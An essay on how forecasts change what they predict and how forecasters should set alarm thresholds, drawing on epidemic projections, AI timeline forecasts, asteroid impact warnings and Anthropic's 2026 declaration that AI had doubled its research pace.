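The epidemiologist can do better by announcing two numbers, a 40% risk if the government does nothing and a 5% risk if it acts. Both are correct whatever the government decides. The government acts because 40% is above its threshold, and the risk falls to 5%.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that this remedy works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition in its "if" clause. Suppose some people stay at home because they read the epidemiologist's forecast, whatever the government does. The risk without government action might then be 30%, and her figure of 40% would be wrong. She could fix this by adding people's behaviour to the condition, for instance by specifying the number of contacts per person per day. Boeken and colleagues prove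 that if she knows only which factors influence which, no weaker requirement guarantees that a correct forecast exists.

Rewarding the forecaster for honesty is harder. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker takes whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the decision-maker takes the first option and her expected score is 0.25. If she claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the second, so her expected score improves to 0.19 and the first option is never tried, which would be the way to test her claim.

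The same loophole can reward alarmism. Suppose the true epidemic risk is 10% without action and 5% with it. If the epidemiologist reports those numbers, the government stays below its threshold for acting, and her expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If she instead reports 40% without action and 5% with it, the government intervenes unnecessarily, and her expected score improves to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

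Boeken and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out, including costs, with a small bonus for accuracy. They also offer methods that correct the forecaster's score for how hard each option's outcome was to predict, or for how likely the decision-maker was to choose that option. These corrections need repeated cases or some chance that the decision-maker will take each option, and no government will leave randomly chosen epidemics alone so that it can score its epidemiologists' forecasts. For a disaster that may happen only once, other experts have to check the forecast of what would happen without action by examining the reasoning behind it.

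### Ebola in 2014

In September 2014 Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. They projected that, without further interventions or changes in people's behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported cases. They also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by the same date if, by late December, about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings where they were unlikely to infect anyone, and those who died were buried safely.

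By that date the two countries had reported just under 19,000 cases. The whole epidemic, including Guinea, reached about 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths. As early as November 2014, *Nature* ran the headline "Models overestimate Ebola cases", and critics have since cited the 1.4 million figure as a failed prediction.

The outcome doesn't refute the CDC's no-action figure, because people did act. Foreign governments sent money, staff and troops, while burial teams went to work and families changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. But this doesn't show that the projection saved a million people from infection. New cases in Liberia peaked around the time the CDC published it, so it can't have been the main reason cases stopped rising there. The *New York Times* reported in 2015 that the eleven treatment units built by American troops had treated only 28 Ebola patients. The projection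 had more time to make a difference in Sierra Leone, where cases kept rising until late in the year.

The condition was also unrealistic. Reaching the 1.4 million figure would require Ebola to infect more than a tenth of the population without anyone changing their behavior. Such a number can show a government what is at stake, but it is a poor guide to what is likely to happen.

### Imperial College's Report 9

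On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published their ninth report on COVID-19. It contained projections for several policies.

| What people in Great Britain do | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| No control measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Patients isolate, their households quarantine and over-70s keep their distance | About 250,000 |
| Patients isolate, households quarantine, everyone keeps their distance and schools close, whenever intensive care fills up | Fewer than 50,000 over two years |

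The team described the first condition as unlikely in the report itself.

Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) traced the report's influence in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*. The British government's scientific advisers had been offering ministers a choice of measures, but on 18 March, two days after first discussing the Imperial paper, they recommended that schools close immediately. The government adopted almost all of the Imperial team's measures within days. Van Basshuysen and colleagues consider these effects well documented. They are less sure how far the projections changed individual behaviour, since people who cut their contacts before any official order may also have been responding to other news.

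On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths might stay below 20,000 with the new restrictions. Some commentators presented this as a retreat from 510,000. He replied, correctly, that his estimate of how deadly the virus was had not changed, and that the lower figure assumed the measures now in force. Nobody could check the 510,000 figure, because it assumed no restrictions. The critics overlooked the lower figure, which could be checked because its assumption roughly held. Deaths in British hospitals passed 20,000 within a month.

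By the end of March 2022, COVID-19 appeared on roughly 190,000 British death certificates. That total is between the second and third rows of the table, but it isn't a clean test of either, because the government lifted and reimposed restrictions on its own schedule, more infectious variants arrived, and vaccines became available sooner than many had expected.

Epidemiologists call conditional forecasts of this kind projections. Van Basshuysen and colleagues point out that a country can move from one projection to another in response to a model without making the model less accurate, so the lockdown didn't show that the projection of 510,000 deaths was wrong. The belief that it was wrong may still have done harm. In autumn 2020 the government's advisers urged a short second lockdown, and ministers refused. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that the earlier projections' reputation for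 pessimism may have contributed to the refusal.

### Choosing a forecast for its effect

In the first epidemic example, the correct forecast was 31%. But if the epidemiologist announces 100% and people believe her, the risk falls to 10%. Should she give a false forecast to lower the risk?

Van Basshuysen and colleagues say no, insisting that "there should be no wishful modelling". But they think a model's good effects can count in its favour afterwards. They compare modellers to a doctor who tells a patient he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he keeps smoking, drinking and avoiding exercise. If he changes his habits and lives, nobody concludes that the doctor is bad at her job.

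The philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard replied in 2022 that influencing events "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". Social distancing has harms, and reasonable people disagree about whether its benefits justify them. A modeller who produces unlikely worst cases to frighten people into distancing has settled that question for them. Donal Khosrowi, one of van Basshuysen's co-authors, shares the worry about manipulation, but he answered in 2023 that he and his co-authors had proposed only to assess the effects a model has already had.

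Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, divides the objections into four possible wrongs. A scientist who shades a forecast for its effect may hide what she is doing, take on a job that belongs to politicians, misrepresent what she studies, and bring about a result the public doesn't want. Ortmann takes all four seriously but doubts that looking only backwards avoids them. If a scientist expects her forecast to change behaviour, she would be dishonest to pretend otherwise when she publishes it. The doctor is also an awkward example for van Basshuysen and colleagues, because she warns her patient in order to change his habits. Ortmann concludes that a scientist can influence people through a forecast without deceiving them. He adds that when she can't avoid a choice that will steer people, at least one of the options must be justifiable.

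A bank regulator can face such a choice. Suppose depositors will stay calm if she puts the chance of their bank's failure at 5% but rush to withdraw their money if she puts it at 90%, and that either forecast would be correct once announced. She can't choose between them on accuracy alone, but clearly she should announce 5%. Publishing a conditional pair of forecasts works for epidemics, but here the pair would be 5% if depositors stay and 90% if they leave, and publishing it might start the run.

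The epidemiologist has no such excuse for announcing 100%, because her problem has only one correct answer. Exaggerating would also work only if people trusted her, and if they find out, they will trust her less and react less next winter, when the danger may be greater.

Van Basshuysen's *Performative Power in Science* later shifted the argument from individual forecasts to their power to change events. That power depends on how many people a forecast reaches, whether they accept it and how relevant it is to them. He worries most when one group's forecasts have far more power than their quality justifies. He argues that scientists should answer for the quality of what they publish and avoid causing very harmful effects, but that responsibility for how much power a forecast has should be shared more widely. This is a better guide than a ban on influence, which every public warning would violate.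 It also suggests that, as a practical safeguard, governments should consult several independent teams before acting on any one team's forecast.

### Forecasting AI at full speed

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has faced these problems. Its website drew almost a million visitors within weeks of the scenario's publication. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down. They told readers that they were aiming for predictive accuracy and not recommending the scenario, though they also hoped to start a debate about how to steer towards a good future. Those aims are compatible as long as the forecasters don't let that hope affect their numbers.

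In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that the project had not made clear whether its dates were when AI would actually reach certain milestones or when it would reach them if nobody deliberately slowed it down. The project's supporting documents implied that the forecasters had allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but the forecasters had not thought much about them, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. Lifland and colleagues decided that all their forecasts from then on would assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, because they thought this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. In their November forecast, they worded the condition as "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

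With this change, a slowdown prompted by the forecast would not count against it, just as the hydrologist's assumption about the dike protected her forecast. Readers should also be careful when comparing the new dates with older ones, because a forecaster who used to allow for a slowdown and now leaves it out will give an earlier date even if she hasn't changed her mind about the technology.

The forecasters still have not said how large a slowdown must be to count as "substantial" under the new condition. A lawsuit that delays one training run by a month probably shouldn't count, and a two-year treaty clearly should, but critics and defenders of the forecast could argue about almost anything in between. The forecasters could settle this now by naming a minimum length of delay.

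The forecast could also affect the date in a way the condition doesn't cover. If investors read that AI will soon automate research, they may pay for more data centres, and the added computing power would make this technically feasible sooner. In the terms of Boeken and colleagues, this is a second route from the forecast to the outcome. The project's model already includes a projection of computing power, so the forecasters could close this route by giving dates for a stated level of investment.

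They have also published a forecast only for the case where governments don't limit training runs. A minister deciding whether to impose a limit needs a forecast for that case too. The August update made this easier to produce because the model now simulates the leading company's training run, which lets the forecasters estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development.

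### Warnings that speed up a race

So far the warnings have mostly made people more careful, but a warning about AI might do the opposite. People who learn from it that AI will soon be dangerous also learn that it will soon be powerful, and they may try to build it first. If warnings reduce the risk as in the first epidemic example, the correct forecast is 31%, but if they raise it by the same amount, so that R(p) = 0.4 + 0.3p, the correct forecast is 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%. A forecaster who doesn't know whether people will slow down or speed up can't choose between the two figures.

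In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, helped to start the American programme. In 1942 the German army gave up its own project because it had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, but the Americans didn't know this and went on to build theirs.

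Something similar seems to have happened in the early years of the AI companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early writer on the risk of extinction from AI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate progress towards human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had some reason to tease a critic, so his ranking deserves caution, but he was in a position to know why he helped start OpenAI.

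Politicians can react in the same way. In a *New York Times* interview in May 2025, Vice-President JD Vance indicated he had read *AI 2027*. When the interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

The main evidence on the other side is that companies have ample reason to race without any warnings. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years, and growth like that attracts competitors. The scenario in *AI 2027* also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and giving priority to acquiring computing power by mid-2026. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues saw no sign that it had done so, though they noted that they were not experts on China. If the scenario had been strongly self-fulfilling, this is one of the first places where the effect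 should have appeared.

Altman's two statements concern a time when few investors took human-level AI seriously, and a handful of worried people could change who entered the field and when. A warning published in 2026 adds much less to what investors already know from company accounts. Governments may respond differently, because Vance's answer depended on what a rival would do rather than on how much money there was to make. A forecaster who writes for governments should give the risk if both countries race, if one pauses alone and if both pause, because a single date leaves out the comparison that Vance was trying to make.

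## How to set alarm thresholds and procedures in advance

A forecaster who waits until she has an alarming forecast to decide whom to tell, and how soon, is likely to decide badly. She can instead set a threshold in advance, which is a level of evidence or probability at which she will take a stated action. A hydrologist, for example, might promise to call the mayor whenever the chance of a flood rises above 10%, and to call again when it drops back. Asteroid astronomers, who have had more practice at this than most forecasters, drew up their rules after an embarrassing week in 1998 and now issue warnings that they expect to withdraw.

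### The asteroid scare of 1998

On 6 December 1997 Jim Scotti, observing from Kitt Peak in Arizona, discovered 1997 XF11, an asteroid between one and two kilometres wide, large enough to threaten civilisation if it hit the Earth. Observers sent measurements of its position to the world's clearing house for such data, the Minor Planet Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which Brian Marsden directed. In early March 1998 Peter Shelus of the University of Texas sent new measurements. Marsden normally held new measurements back for a month. He held these back too, but used them in his own calculation, which put the asteroid's most likely path only 46,000 km from the Earth on 26 October 2028.

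On 11 March 1998, Marsden announced in a circular to astronomers that the asteroid was "virtually certain" to pass closer than the Moon. He had not asked any outside colleague to check his work. In a note for the press, he added that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". The planetary scientist Clark Chapman wrote the fullest account of what followed, which is also the most hostile to Marsden. He reports in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1999) that a press officer at the American Astronomical Society emailed the note to science journalists within half an hour.

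Marsden gave no probability, but his readers could work one out. Suppose the asteroid might pass anywhere within a circle 400,000 km across, centred near the Earth. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so it fills

(12,700 / 400,000)² = 0.1%

of the circle. Alan Harris of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which calculates orbits for NASA, emailed colleagues an estimate of about this size within two hours.

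The mistake was treating the region of possible positions as a circle. Two of Harris's colleagues at JPL, Donald Yeomans and Paul Chodas, asked Marsden for the unpublished measurements and received them about two hours later. Within fifteen minutes, Chodas had shown that the region was more than a thousand times longer than it was wide and missed the Earth altogether. He calculated that the chance of a collision in 2028 was below 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Two astronomers urged Marsden to circulate the result that evening, but he declined. By the next afternoon, Eleanor Helin and Ken Lawrence, also of JPL, had found the asteroid on photographs they had taken in 1990. With eight years of positions instead of three months, both groups calculated that it would miss by nearly a million kilometres.

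### Who had erred

Marsden defended himself that October in a talk to the British Astronomical Association. The printed version, *1997 XF11* (Marsden, 1999), says that he had asked for old images and published the positions where people should look, and that astronomers then found them. He called this "science working at its best". He conceded that "virtually certain" was a little strong, since a later analysis by the Finnish astronomer Karri Muinonen put the chance of a pass inside the Moon's orbit at 72%. He also accepted that a collision in 2028 would have needed something very unusual, such as an earlier encounter with another asteroid. But the Earth's gravity would have changed the asteroid's orbit during the 2028 pass, and he found that the data he had in March allowed for a collision in 2037 or 2040. He put the chance at up to 1 in 100,000.

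Chapman accepts that figure but says it did not justify any hurry, because it is roughly the chance that an undiscovered asteroid wider than a kilometre will strike next year. He also calls it a myth that the old photographs were needed to rule out a collision in 2028, because measurements made up to 22 December 1997 were already enough to put the chance below 1 in 10⁴².

The two sides disagree even about the phone calls. In *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System*, a *Washington Post* report from that week, Sawyer writes that Marsden spent the day giving television interviews and learned of JPL's new calculation late, from reporters. Chapman says he called Marsden around midday and implored him to compare notes with Yeomans, and that Marsden refused. Columbia University's *Run for your lives! (Uh, never mind.)* (1998) reports that many asteroid researchers blamed Yeomans,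 whose separate press release had suggested a dispute they didn't think existed.

Chapman has the better case on the collision, since a colleague could have caught the error in 15 minutes. But Marsden also had a good point when he complained that astronomers had ignored the asteroid until March, and Chapman's own evidence supports him. Positions good enough to rule out a collision had been on Marsden's website for more than two months, but nobody had done the calculation, and the people at JPL who knew how had no funding for it.

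### Rules for the next one

Within a week, NASA asked the researchers to consult one another before alarming the public again. Benny Peiser, an anthropologist who ran an online forum about asteroid impacts, said of false alarms, "the more it happens in the public, the better."

Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa tried a compromise in 1999. He had found a chance of about one in a billion that another asteroid, 1999 AN10, would hit the Earth some decades after a close pass in 2027. He gave several colleagues two weeks to find mistakes in his paper, then put it on his website without announcing it. Peiser came across it and alleged a cover-up, and newspapers around the world ran the story. The private check had protected Milani from error, but it left him open to suspicion because nobody outside the field knew that there was a procedure or when it would end.

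In June 1999 Milani went to a meeting of asteroid specialists in Turin with a slide covered by an opaque sheet. He said the slide showed another asteroid with some chance of hitting the Earth. He asked the meeting to write the rules for releasing such a result, and promised to follow them. By the last day they had a draft, which classed the object as too small and too unlikely to hit (less than one in a million) to need any review, so he took the sheet off. This was a good way to write the rules because nobody in the room knew which answer would suit them.

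The meeting also endorsed the Torino Scale, devised by Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do. Level 3, for example, means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause localized destruction. Since a 2005 revision, the official text for that level has also said that new observations will "most likely" lead to re-assignment to level 0, so anyone who looks up the warning learns that astronomers expect to cancel it.

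Marsden began to release more of his data and to release it much sooner. Milani's group and JPL built automatic systems that search known orbits for possible collisions, and the European Space Agency (ESA) later added a third. All three teams use the positions that the Minor Planet Center publishes, but each uses its own software and decides for itself which measurements to trust.

The last step was to set rules about whom to tell. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which observatories and space agencies formed in 2013, must issue a warning if the chance of an impact exceeds 1% and the object is wider than 10 metres. A 2017 NASA directive requires the agency's planetary defence office to notify the rest of the US government. A separate group of space agencies considers planning a mission to the asteroid if the chance of an impact exceeds 1%, the object is wider than 50 metres and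 the impact is less than 50 years away.

If astronomers issue a warning when the probability of an asteroid impact reaches 1%, and their estimates are well calibrated, they will withdraw about 99 of every 100 warnings. They knowingly accepted this high rate of false alarms because a notification takes little effort and a deflection mission may need many years of preparation.

### Why the probability rises before it falls

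After a few weeks of observations, astronomers know the shape of an asteroid's orbit quite well. They know much less about how far along it the asteroid will be on a given day years later, so its possible positions on that day form a long, thin line. Suppose the line is 1,000,000 km long, the Earth lies on it, and every position is equally likely. The chance of an impact is

12,700 / 1,000,000 = 1.3%.

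New observations then shorten the line to 400,000 km. If the Earth is still on it, the chance is

12,700 / 400,000 = 3.2%.

The asteroid has not changed course. Astronomers have ruled out 600,000 km of possible positions, all of them misses, so the Earth takes up a larger share of the line that remains. Further observations might shorten that line to 100,000 km. The chance of impact would then be nearly 13% if the Earth were still on the line, and zero if it were not.

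In a typical false alarm, the estimated probability of impact rises until observations rule out an impact. Nobody can use this pattern to correct the estimate in advance, because the estimate already includes the chance that the Earth will drop off the line of the asteroid's possible positions. The Earth had a 40% chance of still being on that line when it shrank to 400,000 km, and the probability of impact would then be 3.2%. Multiplying the two gives the 1.3% that astronomers started with.

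### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The rules were first used in full in early 2025. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs the episode for NASA from 36 interviews and about 900 emails.

A telescope in Chile picked up the asteroid on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. The three monitoring systems soon calculated about a 0.05% chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Astronomers thought it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. By 30 December it was at level 1 on the Torino Scale. In January, wildfires forced JPL's orbit analysts out of their offices. Davide Farnocchia kept working on the asteroid from his home in Idaho, and the two European centres continued their own calculations.

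Around 21 January JPL put the chance of impact at about 0.5%, ESA at 0.99% and the Italian centre, which grew out of Milani's work, at 0.89%. The analysts spent two days comparing how they had weighted the measurements. According to Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, they agreed that small differences were acceptable but that all three should cross 1% at the same time, which they did on 27 January. This spared the public another argument between experts like the one in 1998. It also made the three results a little less independent than they looked, and it may have delayed the first notification by a few days. These drawbacks were acceptable with almost eight years to go, but they would not be for an asteroid due next month.

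On the evening of 28 January, Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defence officer, notified the agency's leaders and other parts of the government in writing, adding, "This is not an exercise." The next day the warning network notified the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, which it had previously done only in drills, and on 30 January that office passed the notice on to member states. ESA advised its European partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss.

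At a meeting in Vienna on 4 February, Farnocchia presented simulations of how future observations might change the estimate. It would probably fall below 0.1% before the asteroid faded from view, he said, but in the worst simulated case it rose above 20%. He also worked out how often such warnings should occur. Asteroids of this size hit the Earth about once in 5,000 years, so a 1% warning about one should occur about once in 5,000 × 1% = 50 years.

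By announcing both possibilities, he made sure that neither a collapse nor a further rise would look like a blunder. The announcement also helped the space agencies decide what to do. The asteroid met their criteria for planning a mission, but on 5 February they agreed that it was too early to start and that they would reconsider in late April or early May. They would lose little by waiting, because telescopes would by then have gathered nearly all the data they could get before 2028.

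JPL's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, when ESA's was 2.8% and the Italian centre's was 2.3%. The next day, observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved ESA's figure, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes. By 20 February JPL's was well below 1%. On 24 February, when the chance was down to 0.004%, Fast sent closure notices to the officials and organisations she had warned four weeks earlier.

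### What NASA's review found

Borzych judged the episode a success. Observers shared their data quickly, the three centres could check one another, and everyone who was supposed to receive a notice got one. He worked in the office he was reviewing, so his criticisms are probably more informative than his praise.

The worst problem was that the right people did not hear about the asteroid early enough. Radar could have measured its orbit precisely almost at once, but the asteroid was within range of the Goldstone radar in California only until about 29 December, and the radar's operators did not know that it mattered. An infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed it until 2 January, but its users hadn't heard either. Astronomers who study what asteroids are made of, unlike those who track orbits, generally don't watch the risk lists. The giant radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, which collapsed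 in 2020, could have measured the orbit within a week of discovery as precisely as optical telescopes did after months. That might well have kept the asteroid from ever reaching level 3.

Other faults were smaller. About a fifth of the measurements arrived in an old format that couldn't record a margin of error, and some observers used outdated star catalogues, so analysts had to discount or discard good measurements. NASA staff needed approval from senior officials to publish even basic facts, and ESA published its information first. An amateur posted a fairly accurate map of where the asteroid might hit, and a newspaper redrew it to include several more countries. In past exercises, participants had begun planning a mission at level 1, but in practice even level 3 proved too early.

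Within weeks, NASA's office and the warning network tested one remedy, an automatic alert and a shared chat channel for observers. They tried it when another asteroid, 2025 FA22, reached level 1 in April 2025. The asteroid was back at level 0 a few days later.

The rules also had a gap, because neither NASA's planetary defence office nor the warning network had instructions to monitor lunar impacts. As the danger to the Earth vanished, the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon climbed to 3.8%. The James Webb Space Telescope's last observation before the asteroid became too faint to observe, in May 2025, raised the chance to 4.3%, where it stayed for months. This was higher than the peak for the Earth, and debris from the Moon might damage satellites. Webb found the asteroid again in February 2026, and NASA ruled out a lunar impact the following month.

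### Capability thresholds at AI companies

The leading AI developers have also set thresholds, most of which concern what a model can do. The companies have promised stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set its highest threshold for self-improvement at AI that, for several months, makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. An internal group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework said the company aimed to inform governments if a model reached a critical level and posed a serious risk that the company had not dealt with.

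Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress mattered more than any other in 2026. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning as much improvement in one year as it would otherwise see in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce further acceleration.

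Outside reviewers doubted how Anthropic was measuring AI's effect on its research speed well before the company declared the threshold met. In May, METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it said the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

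METR read the private version and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that it had not. Either way, the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" didn't show how close the indicator was to 2. The astronomers avoided this problem by publishing the number itself, so anyone could see that 0.99% was nearly 1%.

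On the same day, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measure, a combined benchmark score, grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure is 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

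*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not giving its official view, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had. The company said it had reached this decision by considering how fast its work was advancing overall and what it expected later models to do, and that the evidence from current models was not the basis. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain.

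Anthropic was right to count expected accelerations. Every asteroid warning is also a forecast, and progress can be measured only after the research that produced it. The company admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But "expect" is too vague for an alarm threshold because it doesn't specify a probability. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies roughly even odds that the pace had at least doubled, while astronomers notify the United Nations at a 1% chance of impact. If Anthropic had promised to tell the public as soon as the chance of a doubling passed 10%, it would almost certainly have had to do so by August.

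| | 2024 YR4 | AI-accelerated progress at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the data | Anyone, through the Minor Planet Center | Anthropic, and METR for eleven weeks |
| Who makes the estimate | Three centres, separately | Anthropic, with METR as outside reviewer |
| Threshold | 1% chance of impact | A doubling of the pace, observed or expected |
| Who hears of it | US agencies and UN member states, within three days | Anyone who reads a securities filing |
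| What follows | More observations, then a decision on a mission | Anthropic is "evaluating the implications" |
| What ends the warning | A negligible chance of impact, then closure notices | Anthropic has named no figure or date |

The first row resembles 1998 more than 2025. Marsden withheld some measurements for a month, which delayed a check that took only fifteen minutes once he released them. Fear of helping competitors is a better reason for secrecy, and Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR access. But METR could not publish some of the material, including Anthropic's forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't examine the expectations on which the company based its decision.

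METR is also a single reviewer. It took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and it did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems. A second team with the same data might have chosen a different method and reached a figure closer to 1.4 or 2.8. It would be useful to see such a disagreement, just as it was useful to see 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3% side by side. Second reviews may become more necessary, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

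Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. For this stage, the company plans to record all critical AI development work, use AI to watch for threats from both staff and AI systems, and submit its risk reports to outside review. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A government that received a notice like the UN circular would at least know that the question of those stricter measures had come up.

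Anthropic might want to withdraw its determination if progress slowed, or if better measurements showed that the true figure was closer to 1.4. But it has not said how much acceleration it expects, from which models or by when, so nobody outside can tell what would justify withdrawing it. It could have written, for instance, that it expects 2.5 times the old pace by June 2027 and will withdraw the warning if two outside teams both find less than 1.5. Outside teams matter because a company that cancels its own alarm may also free itself from expensive precautions, whereas Fast had nothing to gain from announcing that 2024 YR4 would miss.

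## How to change an estimate when the science changes

New observations let astronomers cut their estimate of the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth from 3.1% to almost nothing within a week. Experts on nuclear war or climate change seldom get such decisive observations. Their evidence arrives over decades, much of it from better models and from arguments about assumptions, and outsiders can find it hard to tell whether experts have revised an estimate for good reasons or are just backing down.

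### Revisions nobody can predict

Suppose an engineer puts the chance that an old dam will fail by 2050 at 20%. She will inspect it next month and thinks there is a 25% chance of finding deep cracks, which would raise her estimate to 50%. Finding no cracks must then lower it to 10%, because

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%.

A forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. If the engineer expected the inspection to leave her estimate at 30% on average, she would already have reason to say 30%. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. The philosopher Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people often violate it, because they sort themselves into like-minded groups and their beliefs then move in a predictable direction.

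The rule applies only to a fixed event, such as a dam failing by 2050. "Failure within ten years" refers to a different period each year, so an engineer's estimate for an ageing dam can rise every year even if the engineer has made no mistake.

Suppose a second engineer has published these estimates that another dam will fail by 2050:

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
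| 10% | 13% | 17% | 22% | 28% | 35% |

The forecaster raised her estimate in all five revisions. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of five revisions in the same direction would be only 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. Perhaps she found evidence in 2021 that justified an estimate of 35% and has accounted for a little more of it each year.

That is weak grounds for accusing her. Among twenty engineers who revise perfectly, there is a 72% chance that at least one will have such a run, and critics will pick out that engineer's record. Rises and falls also need not be equally likely. In the asteroid warnings, the estimates rose in small steps and then fell suddenly. Of 100 dams initially given a 10% chance of failure, about ten should fail. If the estimates for more than 29 of them later reached 35%, more than ten should fail, so as many as 29% of flawless forecasts could rise from 10%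 to 35%.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a better test, which adds up the squares of a forecaster's revisions until the outcome is known. For events that start at probability p, the total should average p(1 − p), which is 0.09 here. A lower average means the forecaster reacts too little to evidence, and a higher one means she reacts too much. The squares of the second engineer's five revisions add up to 0.0135, which makes her look slow to react. But if the dam survives and her estimate drops from 35% to zero, that drop adds 0.1225 and brings her total to 0.136, which is above average. Because one outcome can change a total this much, the test needs dozens of resolved forecasts.

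*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If experts do the same, their estimates will change too much in response to minor news and too slowly after a decisive study, so repeated revisions in the same direction deserve the most suspicion after such a study.

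### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) recounts how the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco read their study and realised that the loss of sunlight could cause severe cold. He called the effect "nuclear winter". Burning cities produce soot, which absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, so the smoke rises. If it reaches the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, it can shade the ground for years. Crops then fail, and hunger may kill more people than the explosions did.

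Turco, Carl Sagan and three NASA scientists published their estimate in *Science* in December 1983. They calculated that after a war of several thousand megatons, temperatures on land could drop to between −15 and −25 °C. They modeled the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, seasons or an ocean to warm the land, though they acknowledged that the ocean would make the cold less severe.

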